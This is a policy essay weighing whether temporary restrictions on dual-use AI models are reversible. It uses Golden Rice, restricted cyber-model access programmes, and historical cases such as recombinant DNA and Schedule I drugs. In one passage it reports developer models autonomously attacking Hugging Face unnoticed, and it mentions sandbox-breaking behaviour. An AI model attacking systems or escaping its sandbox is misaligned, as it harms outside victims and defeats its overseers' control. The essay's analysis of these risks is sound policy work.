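Golden Rice is rice genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype by 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but a decade later no country had approved the rice for cultivation.

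Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million healthy life years to the delay of Golden Rice in the ten years from 2002, or 2.0 million without discounting later years. Their measure combines years lost to early death with years of ill health, and they deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions about how well the rice would work. They classed 74% of the health benefits as irreversible, because these came from preventing deaths, blindness and scarring of the eye. The rest came from preventing illnesses that people can recover from, such as measles.

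Wesseler and Zilberman then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, which builds on Arrow and Fisher's work on irreversible decisions, the government fears that approval will bring a large irreversible cost, and it expects to learn in about ten years whether it will. They give the fear an even chance of being groundless. If the government approves the rice at once, it gains net benefits of $2.76 billion but bears the feared cost. If it waits, it approves the rice only if the fear proves groundless. Waiting is better only if the feared cost is above about $1.7 billion, which they express as $199 million a year over ten years.

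That figure is the smallest feared cost that would justify the delay under their assumptions. It is not an estimate of any danger from the rice or of the value of the lost health, which comes to about $707 million when each healthy year is worth $500, a figure they acknowledge is low. They also deduct the whole feared cost from immediate approval, even though there is an even chance that the fear is groundless. If they had weighted the cost by that chance, the threshold would have been twice as high, about $3.4 billion.

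The main criticism concerns the starting date. According to Washington University in St. Louis (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame, because Golden Rice had not succeeded in breeders' test plots in the Philippines. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) quotes them calling the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly" and noting that in 2017 the International Rice Research Institute still described the development of suitable Asian varieties as unfinished.

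Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had taken the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation had itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so developing several at once is expensive. Breeders therefore worked mainly from one insertion and crossed it into local varieties, although testing several in parallel might have succeeded sooner. Critics also said that other remedies for vitamin A deficiency existed. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that the deficiency was still widespread in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the alternatives were likely to cost more.

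Both accounts may be partly right, and the estimate depends heavily on when the rice could have reached Indian farmers without the extra regulation. If the earliest possible date was 2007, the restriction caused about half of the undiscounted loss. If the rice could not have been ready before 2012, the restriction caused none of the loss in those ten years. Critics of a restriction should have to show which benefits would have arrived without it, just as critics of a release have to show its marginal risk.

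That may be easier for an AI model that is ready to publish than for a crop that still needs years of breeding, but the most valuable uses of a new model often depend on other work. If drug trials take five years, a tool that proposes promising drugs saves nobody in its first year. But if withholding the tool delays every later step by six months, patients still get the drug six months late.

### When are the losses bounded?

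A defender of the irreversibility argument can accept that restriction does lasting harm and answer that most of this harm is bounded, while some harm from release is not. If restriction delays a medicine, the deaths from that delay add up each month until the medicine reaches patients, so whoever imposes the restriction can limit the total by keeping the delay short. An epidemic that someone started with the help of a published model could keep growing after everyone had recognised that publishing it was a mistake.

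The example shows how large the harm has to be for this answer to succeed. Let H be the loss from a harmful tool, which has been 100 so far. If the developer is certain to learn the truth, waiting is better when H is above 25 + 5c. If the delay destroys the whole later benefit of 30, then c is 0.8 × 30 = 24, and waiting is better when H is above 145. When c includes only the tool's own lost benefits, it can't exceed 24, so waiting is always better for H above 145 as long as the chance of harm remains 0.2.

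The seriousness of each irreversible loss also matters. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but gives nobody a reason for special precautions. A company's cost of changing suppliers is closer to the loss of a wisdom tooth than to an epidemic. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, complains in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that opponents of precaution talk as though every choice carried equivalent risks on both sides. Its example is offshore oil drilling, where it sees a catastrophic risk in drilling and no appreciable risk in not drilling if people simply used less energy. A two-month delay to test a model that might help someone make a biological weapon could be a similar case.

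The answer is much weaker for harms such as fraud, which can be serious but are limited, and many victims can be compensated. The developer then has to compare two limited losses, and the lasting losses from restriction may well be larger.

The argument also fails if the withheld tool would have prevented a catastrophe of the same size. Suppose a model could help a criminal design a virus but could also cut vaccine development and production from a year to a month. If a natural epidemic began during the restriction, the deaths from withholding the model might have no obvious limit either. The choice would then depend on which disaster was more likely and how much the model would affect each. Dario Amodei's point that defence against a pandemic takes years suggests that present tools would help attackers more, but a tool that removed that delay would weaken his argument.

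A loss that grows every year is limited only if the restriction ends. The Golden Rice delay had no fixed end date. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024. If a temporary restriction on AI tools became permanent in the same way, people would keep losing the benefits each year, and defenders of the restriction could no longer describe this as a small loss accepted in exchange for time to learn.

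## Does restricted access concentrate offensive capability?

A developer that restricts a dual-use tool still has it, and so do the customers it approves and, in most cases, its government. If the tool finds flaws in software, they can break into systems that outsiders cannot, while outsiders have no equally good way to test their own defences. Opponents of restriction argue that concentrating offensive capability like this may do as much lasting harm as releasing a dangerous tool.

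Restricted access gives insiders a temporary lead, which they can use to gain advantages that outlast the restriction. An intelligence agency with six months' exclusive use of the tool could enter foreign networks and install backdoors that would still work after everyone else had the tool. A developer could use its best model to help build the next one and stay ahead of its competitors. Insiders who benefited from the restriction would also have good reason to argue for keeping it.

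If those advantages grew so large that courts, voters and competitors could no longer reverse them, the effect would be irreversible even if the government later lifted the restriction. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle would then give regulators a reason to avoid both restricting the tool and releasing it, and they would have to compare the two dangers.

### How likely must entrenchment be?

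Entrenchment here means such a permanent shift of power, and p is the probability that a restriction causes it. If entrenchment in the numerical example causes a loss to society of 100, the same as a harmful tool, and the developer is certain to learn the truth, then waiting is worth 24 − 100p and releasing now is worth 9. Waiting is therefore better only if p is below 0.15.

A much smaller chance of entrenchment, p, is enough when the developer may learn nothing. In the earlier example with three months of testing, waiting was worth only 10.4, and a 1.4% chance of entrenchment would reduce that to 9.

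The risk also grows with time. If it were 1% a month, then after about 16 months waiting would become worse than releasing, even if the developer were certain to learn the truth at the end. At 5% a month, this would happen after just over three months.

These calculations treat the loss as permanent. If a court or a new government could later undo half of it, the threshold under full learning would rise from 0.15 to 0.30.

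### Who had access in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, including some in power, water and healthcare, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new members included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026), which cites the Financial Times. NATO's access is more relevant to offensive capability than a water company's, because a military alliance may want to attack networks as well as defend them.

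Access to the newer Mythos models then shifted toward US organisations. After the government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations with the government's approval (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it went only to a set of US organisations (tbreak, 2026). By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. At the end of that month, Anthropic also offered it to US public-sector security teams on cloud servers built for sensitive government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

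OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools, can discover new flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened systems. Ordinary customers get Astra with standard safeguards, and a small group of "alpha testers" received its advanced cyber functions first. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

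OpenAI's Daybreak access programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defensive work, while Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. OpenAI had planned to offer Astra's advanced functions to Blue members after the alpha testers, but under the rules in force in late November, only Red members could use them, and individuals could not apply for Red. A more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to only some Red customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

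| 2026 | Restricted tool | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 partners |
| June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of US organisations |
| September | Astra's advanced cyber functions | A small, unnamed group that included the US government |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers |
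| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Both companies widened access over the year, but they often went back to a small group when they had a stronger model. Temporary restrictions on individual models may therefore add up to a permanent gap. If so, p depends on how long the whole series of restrictions lasts, and a promise to release one model soon does little to reduce p.

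The size of the gap is harder to judge. Mythos 5.2 still shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, so an outsider who defeated Fable's safeguards would have much of what the insiders have. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found for an unnamed security firm were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. If the figure is typical, other leading models can find most of the same bugs, though some of those models may be restricted too. Open models also trail closed ones by only four to seven months in cybersecurity. Opponents of restriction who rely on that short lag can't easily also claim that insiders will keep any one ability to themselves for years.

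Developers have more access than any other insiders. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped it write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. CNA reports that OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says that OpenAI reported all the flaws and that their owners patched them. On either account, one private company for a time had a collection of exploits that many intelligence agencies would have wanted.

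### Who decides, and who checks?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. These criteria leave it a lot of discretion, and no contract or purchase guarantees access. Price isn't the main obstacle at Anthropic either, since Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text).

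Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in the industry, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms that get access have an advantage over competitors that don't. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to favour large customers, although it is not evidence that it does.

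Outside organisations check the models more than they check the decisions about who gets access. The UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such tests can show what a model will do when asked to attack a network, but not whether Anthropic chose the right customers or what those customers did later. OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak do not provide for an outside auditor either.

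The US government has some control over these programmes, but it also uses them. It approved the return of Mythos 5, it was among the first testers of Astra's advanced functions, and its agencies can now apply for Mythos 5.2. A government that benefits from an offensive capability may not strictly supervise the companies that supply it.

Some approved users also have reason to want the gap to last. Brad Medairy leads national cybersecurity at the government contractor Booz Allen, which took part in Anthropic's early programme. In Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, he called finding vulnerabilities "a clear U.S. advantage" and "an important differentiator to maintain". He was arguing for stronger American defences, but the United States could not keep that advantage if everyone had the same tools.

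### Howard's case against a privileged few

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replies to proposals for licensing the most capable models. Howard warns that restricting access could concentrate capability. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A government that wanted to rule out misuse would therefore, in his view, have to limit the public to a narrow, controlled service.

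People with the full model would then have a growing lead, because they could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build better models. Anyone who wanted power would try to join them. Some would steal a copy or bribe an employee for one, and others would seek senior posts in the companies and agencies that controlled access. A large company or a government could train its own model, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million in 2023. He concludes that licensing would leave only big companies, governments and organised criminals with the technology.

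Howard uses the irreversibility argument against regulation. He warns that the effects of regulation may be impossible to undo, and he asks lawmakers not to rush, so that they keep their options open while society learns more. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, with the licensing law as the irreversible act.

Howard also thinks the danger depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress stalls, licensing will do modest harm. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the people who control it may become more powerful than any state. But in that case a bad release would do more harm as well. Suppose that both losses in the example, from a harmful tool and from entrenchment, are L instead of 100. If the developer is certain to learn the truth, waiting is better when

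(0.2 − p)L > 5.

When L is very large, the 5 hardly matters, and waiting is better as long as p is below the probability that the tool is harmful, which is 0.2. If the truth emerges only with probability q, p has to be below 0.2q. Raising both stakes equally therefore doesn't settle the argument for either side. At very high stakes, the choice depends on whether a restriction is more likely to prevent a disaster or to entrench somebody.

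Later events have undercut part of Howard's essay. He assured readers that "We have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Three years later, OpenAI was restricting a model because it could break into a well-defended browser.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on single points of failure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection to "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that these policies reduce competition, so more applications rely on the same model, and an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also expect governments that rely on nonproliferation to neglect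 other defences, which would leave society exposed if a model's weights leaked.

A company that restricts access to a powerful model can become a single point of failure, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Thieves who copy the model's weights gain an offensive capability that most of their victims have never been able to test their defenses against. The open letter of July 2026 raised a similar worry about reliance on a few providers, and Commey's sensitivity tests allow for a permanent loss of this kind under controlled access.

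In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They call efforts like Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help with their defences. A cheaper way to train models could suddenly make a restriction useless, and the damage would be worse if nobody had used the delay to protect these weaker targets. This criticism is mainly about relying on restriction. A government could both hold back a model and pay for hospital security, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at the second.

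Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their policy of promoting open models might make an uncontrollable superintelligent AI harder to contain, if such an AI is a real possibility. They also object to putting probabilities on dangers from AI, since neither similar past events nor precise models support the figures. Their objection applies equally to the 0.2 in the example and to any estimate of p. The example can show how likely entrenchment would have to be to change the decision, but not how likely it is.

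### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei responded to the charge of concentration in a post on X in August 2026. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to scaling laws, not regulation. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers put more resources into building them, and they favour the richest developers with or without a restriction. Amodei thought open weights were somewhat better in this respect but merely shifted power to whoever had the most chips.

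If he is right, restriction causes only part of the danger. Suppose the chance of entrenchment is 10% if the developer releases the tool and 15% if it waits. Releasing is then worth 9 − 10 = −1, and waiting is worth 24 − 15 = 9. Waiting is still better by 10, because it adds only five percentage points to the risk of entrenchment.

Amodei's point about chips applies better to large campaigns than to single attacks. An organisation with thousands of chips can run an open model against far more targets than a volunteer can. But many people could afford the $1,000 attack on Firefox users that GLM 5.3 carried out. Publishing weights may therefore let many people carry out a single attack, while only a few could carry out thousands.

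Amodei also argued that institutions such as courts can decentralise power. He favours rules that address the dangers of AI and constrain the leading companies while leaving room for open models. He supports a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. He noted that Anthropic had backed policies that slow the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage.

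Courts can act against a company that abuses its market position if somebody brings a case and has evidence. They are much less useful against secret attacks, since a company may never discover that an agency has entered its network. An industry body would probably depend on the leading developers for expertise, and Howard feared that a licensing board would fall under the influence of the companies it licensed. Amodei's institutions could reduce p, but the size of the reduction would depend on whether they could see what insiders did.

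Others want to open frontier AI work to more people. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez also reject having to choose between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without proper oversight.

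Anthropic has also begun to share some of what Mythos finds without sharing its ability to attack. Claude Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, even if they have not passed Anthropic's vetting for cybersecurity work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a similar arrangement for the earlier Mythos 5, in which the user receives a vulnerability report or a patch but the model refuses to carry out an attack.

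Patching leaves the offensive capability with insiders but makes it less valuable, because they cannot exploit a repaired flaw. Some of Anthropic's early partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. However, Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and patching flaws the main bottleneck, rather than finding them. Newer models also find flaws that older ones missed. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Insiders may therefore gain new unknown flaws with each model, until defenders catch up.

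### Has anyone abused restricted access?

In their descriptions of these programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI report no case of an approved user using a restricted model to attack someone else. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its identity checks to prevent all misuse.

The clearest documented harm came from a developer's own models. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included one that OpenAI had never released, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later, according to Forlini. The models planned and carried out the attack autonomously, so this was a failure of control rather than an abuse of power. But it shows that a capability only insiders have can harm outsiders, and that a developer may not notice when its own models attack another company. Deliberate misuse by an employee who knew how to avoid notice might be even harder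 to detect.

The absence of reported abuse is weak evidence that none has happened. Journalists can't investigate testers whom OpenAI will not name. The companies monitor their own customers, and a scandal would cost them business. Anthropic retains Mythos data for 30 days by default, but some customers already had agreements under which it retains none. Eligible customers can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2 until a new monitoring system is ready. Intelligence agencies try to keep their successful operations secret, sometimes for decades.

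Security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA relays. Their complaint is evidence that restriction can hold back legitimate defenders, but not that insiders have misused their access.

The programmes are also very new. Project Glasswing was less than eight months old at the end of November. Even if outsiders could see everything, they could infer little from eight months without entrenchment, which would be 92% likely at a monthly risk of 1% and still 66% likely at 5%.

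A p of 0.15 looks too high for one cyber tool that a developer withholds for three months while open models catch up. It is harder to dismiss for an indefinite system of licences covering every leading model, especially if the government issuing them also used the models in secret. In both cases the estimate is a judgement about institutions, because the record of past restrictions on AI is too short to calculate a rate.

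Independent auditors could learn more if the companies let them inspect rejected applications and a sample of what approved users did. They might find early signs of trouble, such as a member testing systems it had no permission to enter, or a developer turning away its competitors. They would learn least about military and intelligence users, who have the strongest reasons to use an offensive tool and whose records governments are unlikely to open.

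## Are restrictions, and the means of enforcing them, ever undone?

The second premise of the irreversibility argument is that whoever imposes a restriction can relax it. This is true, since a legislature can repeal its own laws and a company can change its own release policy. But the argument also needs people to relax the restriction once they learn that the tool is safe, and they may not.

Let r be the probability that the authorities lift a restriction after learning that it was needless. In the numerical example, a developer who is certain to learn the truth can expect only 24r from waiting, instead of 24. Releasing now is still worth 9, so it is better than waiting when r is below 0.375. A restriction that is always lifted, but only after half the benefit is lost, has the same effect as an r of 0.5.

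The authorities may also have to decide without having learned anything. Suppose the chance of learning the truth, q, is 0.4. If the authorities are as willing to lift a restriction when the evidence is unclear as when it is good, waiting is worth 12r, and r has to exceed 0.75. If they keep the restriction until somebody proves the tool safe, waiting is worth 24 × 0.4 × r = 9.6r, and r has to exceed about 0.94. Imposing a restriction is therefore much harder to justify if it will stay until somebody proves the tool safe.

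The size of the possible harm matters too. If a harmful tool would cause a loss of 50 instead of 100, releasing now is worth 19, and restriction is better only if r exceeds 0.79, even with full learning. If the loss would be above 145, restriction is better even if nobody ever lifts it. Doubts about r therefore weaken the case for restriction most when the possible harm is serious but limited.

### Three restrictions and what became of them

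In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins, might escape from a laboratory. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions graded by risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside for riskier experiments, and prohibited a few experiments.

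Later evidence was reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease concluded at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes added. Government scientists tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

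The recombinant DNA guidelines were easier to relax than restrictions on AI might be, for several reasons. They were conditions on research grants, so the NIH could change them without asking Congress, which considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. Research also continued under the precautions and kept producing evidence. And the organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the main question was whether accidents were likely, which scientists could study with bacteria and mice. Such experiments would not show what criminals would do with a published AI model. Even so, the guidelines, though much reduced, and the local biosafety committees that apply them are still in place half a century later.

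The AI Diffusion Rule ended much faster, and for different reasons. The US Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have let companies ship advanced AI chips fairly freely to 18 allied countries, limited shipments to most others, and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, though not of published weights. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department cited the burden on American companies and the offence to countries whose shipments would be limited, not new evidence about the security risks.

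This is good evidence that a new government can drop a restriction quickly, but weaker evidence about r, which concerns restrictions that somebody has shown to be needless. The withdrawal also did not settle American policy on chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that by November 2026 members of both parties wanted to add new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

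Limits on psychedelic drugs have lasted much longer. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors gave LSD and similar drugs to tens of thousands of patients. In 1970 Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, which put LSD and psilocybin in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Act allowed research only by people who had a special registration and met strict storage rules. Human studies in the United States had almost stopped by the end of the 1970s. The psychiatrist Rick Strassman spent about two years getting permission to give the psychedelic DMT to volunteers, and began only in 1990.

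David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in *Effects of Schedule I Drug Laws on Neuroscience Research and Treatment Innovation* (2013) that these laws had seriously held back research. A drug could leave Schedule I if it had an accepted medical use, but establishing one required clinical trials, which Schedule I itself made slow and expensive. A 1971 United Nations convention also put the same drugs under strict international control, so even if Congress had wanted to loosen the restriction, it would have had to take the treaty into account.

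However, the law was probably not the only cause. Matthew Oram, in *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy* (2018), attributes much of the decline to a 1962 law that required drug makers to prove effectiveness in controlled trials, a method poorly suited to psychedelic therapy. It is also unclear how much of the restriction was unnecessary. In August 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MDMA, another Schedule I drug, for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for a further trial. LSD and psilocybin were still in Schedule I then, 54 years after the Act.

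| Restriction | Who imposed it | Who relaxed it | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Scientists | Scientists at Asilomar, 1975 | Agreement on precautions |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | NIH | NIH, from 1978 | Expert reviews and laboratory tests |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department under a new president, May 2025 | Costs to companies and diplomacy |
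| Schedule I limits on LSD and psilocybin, 1970 | Congress | Nobody, as of August 2024 | Trials resumed, but had not yet met the legal test |

Nobody can calculate r from a few hand-picked cases. Such cases tend to be old restrictions that survive, because people still complain about them, while most people have forgotten the ones that lasted a few months. To estimate r properly, a researcher would list every restriction of one kind, such as every American export control since 1950, then identify the ones that proved needless and count how many of those ended. Identifying the needless ones would be difficult, because people who want to keep a restriction seldom agree that it proved needless.

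The cases suggest that a restriction is easier to undo when one organisation can end it by itself. The NIH could amend its own guidelines, and the Commerce Department could withdraw its own rule. One organisation could also end OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 or the 18-day suspension of Fable 5, and both ended quickly. Changing the status of LSD, however, meant satisfying a statutory test backed by a treaty. It would be reasonable to assume a higher r for a developer's own policy than for a law that Congress has to repeal.

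### Why restrictions outlast their reasons

Officials have more to lose from allowing something harmful than from forbidding something useful. In 1962 President Kennedy rightly gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. But reviewers do not get medals for approving a good drug a year early, because the patients saved do not know that the early approval saved them. Likewise, an official who lifts a restriction on an AI tool can expect blame if a criminal uses the tool in an attack. If the official keeps the restriction, and a software maintainer without the tool misses a flaw that ends up harming a hospital, the maintainer and the hospital will probably not know whom to blame.

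Some people also profit from restrictions. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how they end up on the same side as people with moral reasons for supporting a rule. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. An AI licensing law could likewise draw support from people who sincerely fear epidemics and from companies that would otherwise lose customers to open models. The companies' interest would help keep the law in force even if it became unnecessary, though it would not show that the law was unnecessary.

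A strict ban can also prevent the research that would justify lifting it, as Schedule I partly did. In the example, such a ban reduces q, the chance of learning the truth, as well as r. If only the developer's employees may study a model, outside researchers can't show that its dangers were exaggerated, and the public has some reason to distrust the developer if it claims they were. The recombinant DNA guidelines avoided this problem by letting scientists continue most of their work under precautions.

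The AI Diffusion Rule had few of these protections. It burdened Nvidia, large cloud companies and foreign governments, all of which could complain effectively. A rule that mainly burdened volunteer maintainers and small start-ups would have weaker opponents. So r may well be lowest for restrictions that shield large companies from competition, which are the ones opponents of restriction fear most.

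### What it would take to stop copies

A government that wants to keep a few developers from publishing new models can license those developers and inspect their work. Training a leading model requires large data centres, which are hard to hide. The government can also require developers to keep control of models they host. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a bill of this kind, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. He supports it, but points out that a model with open weights cannot have a kill switch, and in effect the bill exempts such models.

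Stopping the spread of weights that people already have is much harder. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had shared them over BitTorrent, a network in which users send files directly to one another. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people continued to share the files. People can also send weights by post, since even Kimi K3, at an estimated 3.4 terabytes, would fit on one large hard disk.

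Chips are easier to control than files, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. American policy shows how such controls tend to expand. Chinese developers who could not buy restricted chips found they could rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers want to attach to the defence bill, would legally require location checks on exported chips. Each measure makes sense given the gap it closes, but none would reach a small model that runs on a personal computer. To find such models, a government would have to inspect private machines.

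The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could have made the world forget the method, and among billions of people a few would have used it. Bostrom argues that to survive such a discovery, states would need to be able to stop almost anyone from acting on it.

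Bostrom's illustration is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers look into anything suspicious. He thinks the possibility of a black ball gives some reason to want the capacity for such surveillance, but he does not recommend building the system now. He recognises that it could help a tyrant take and hold power, and that preparing it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

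Bostrom's argument assumes a harm far above 145, where restriction is the better choice in the example even if r is zero. The main objection to his panopticon is therefore that it would surely raise p, the chance that a restriction permanently entrenches whoever controls it. The argument applies better to a model that could reliably guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus than to one that finds software flaws. If the virus model's weights were already public, a government would have to choose between intrusive enforcement and relying on vaccines and other defences, and it would have been much easier to prevent the release.

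The means of enforcement may be harder to undo than the restriction itself. A legislature can repeal a licensing law in a day, but the agency will still have staff and a budget, and will look for other work. Chips with built-in location checks will stay in use for years. Copies of the agency's records of who ran which models may persist, just as copies of a model do. In the example, these leftovers count as a loss that remains after the restriction is lifted. If r is 0.8, waiting is worth 19.2, and a remaining loss above 10.2 would make release the better choice.

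### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of this problem in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the US government takes on new powers in wars and depressions and gives up some of them afterwards, but not enough to return to where it would have been without the crisis. New agencies and the people who benefit from them defend their positions. Courts that approve a power in an emergency set a precedent, and the public gets used to the power. This tendency of powers to outlast the purpose they were taken for is called the ratchet effect.

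For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the United States. Congress made employers start deducting federal income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

Plenty of evidence counts against the thesis that crises permanently enlarge government. US federal spending fell from over 40% of national income in 1944 to about 12% in 1948, not far above the 10% of 1940. Wartime price controls ended after both world wars. Sweden stayed out of both wars and still built one of the largest governments in Europe, so crises can't be the only reason governments grow. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected that supporters of the civil liberties version of the thesis rarely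 explain why voters, legislators and judges would be unable to reverse a measure after the emergency. They also noted that American civil liberties had generally recovered after wars.

These examples may differ because people are more likely to end powers that regularly affect them. Price controls annoyed shoppers and shopkeepers every day, and politicians gained votes by ending them. The 1917 Act went mostly unnoticed between emergencies, so nobody had much reason to campaign against it. If that is right, ordinary limits on who may use an AI tool are more likely to end than a standing power to shut models down, which would bother almost no one until a government used it.

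### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed such a power in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

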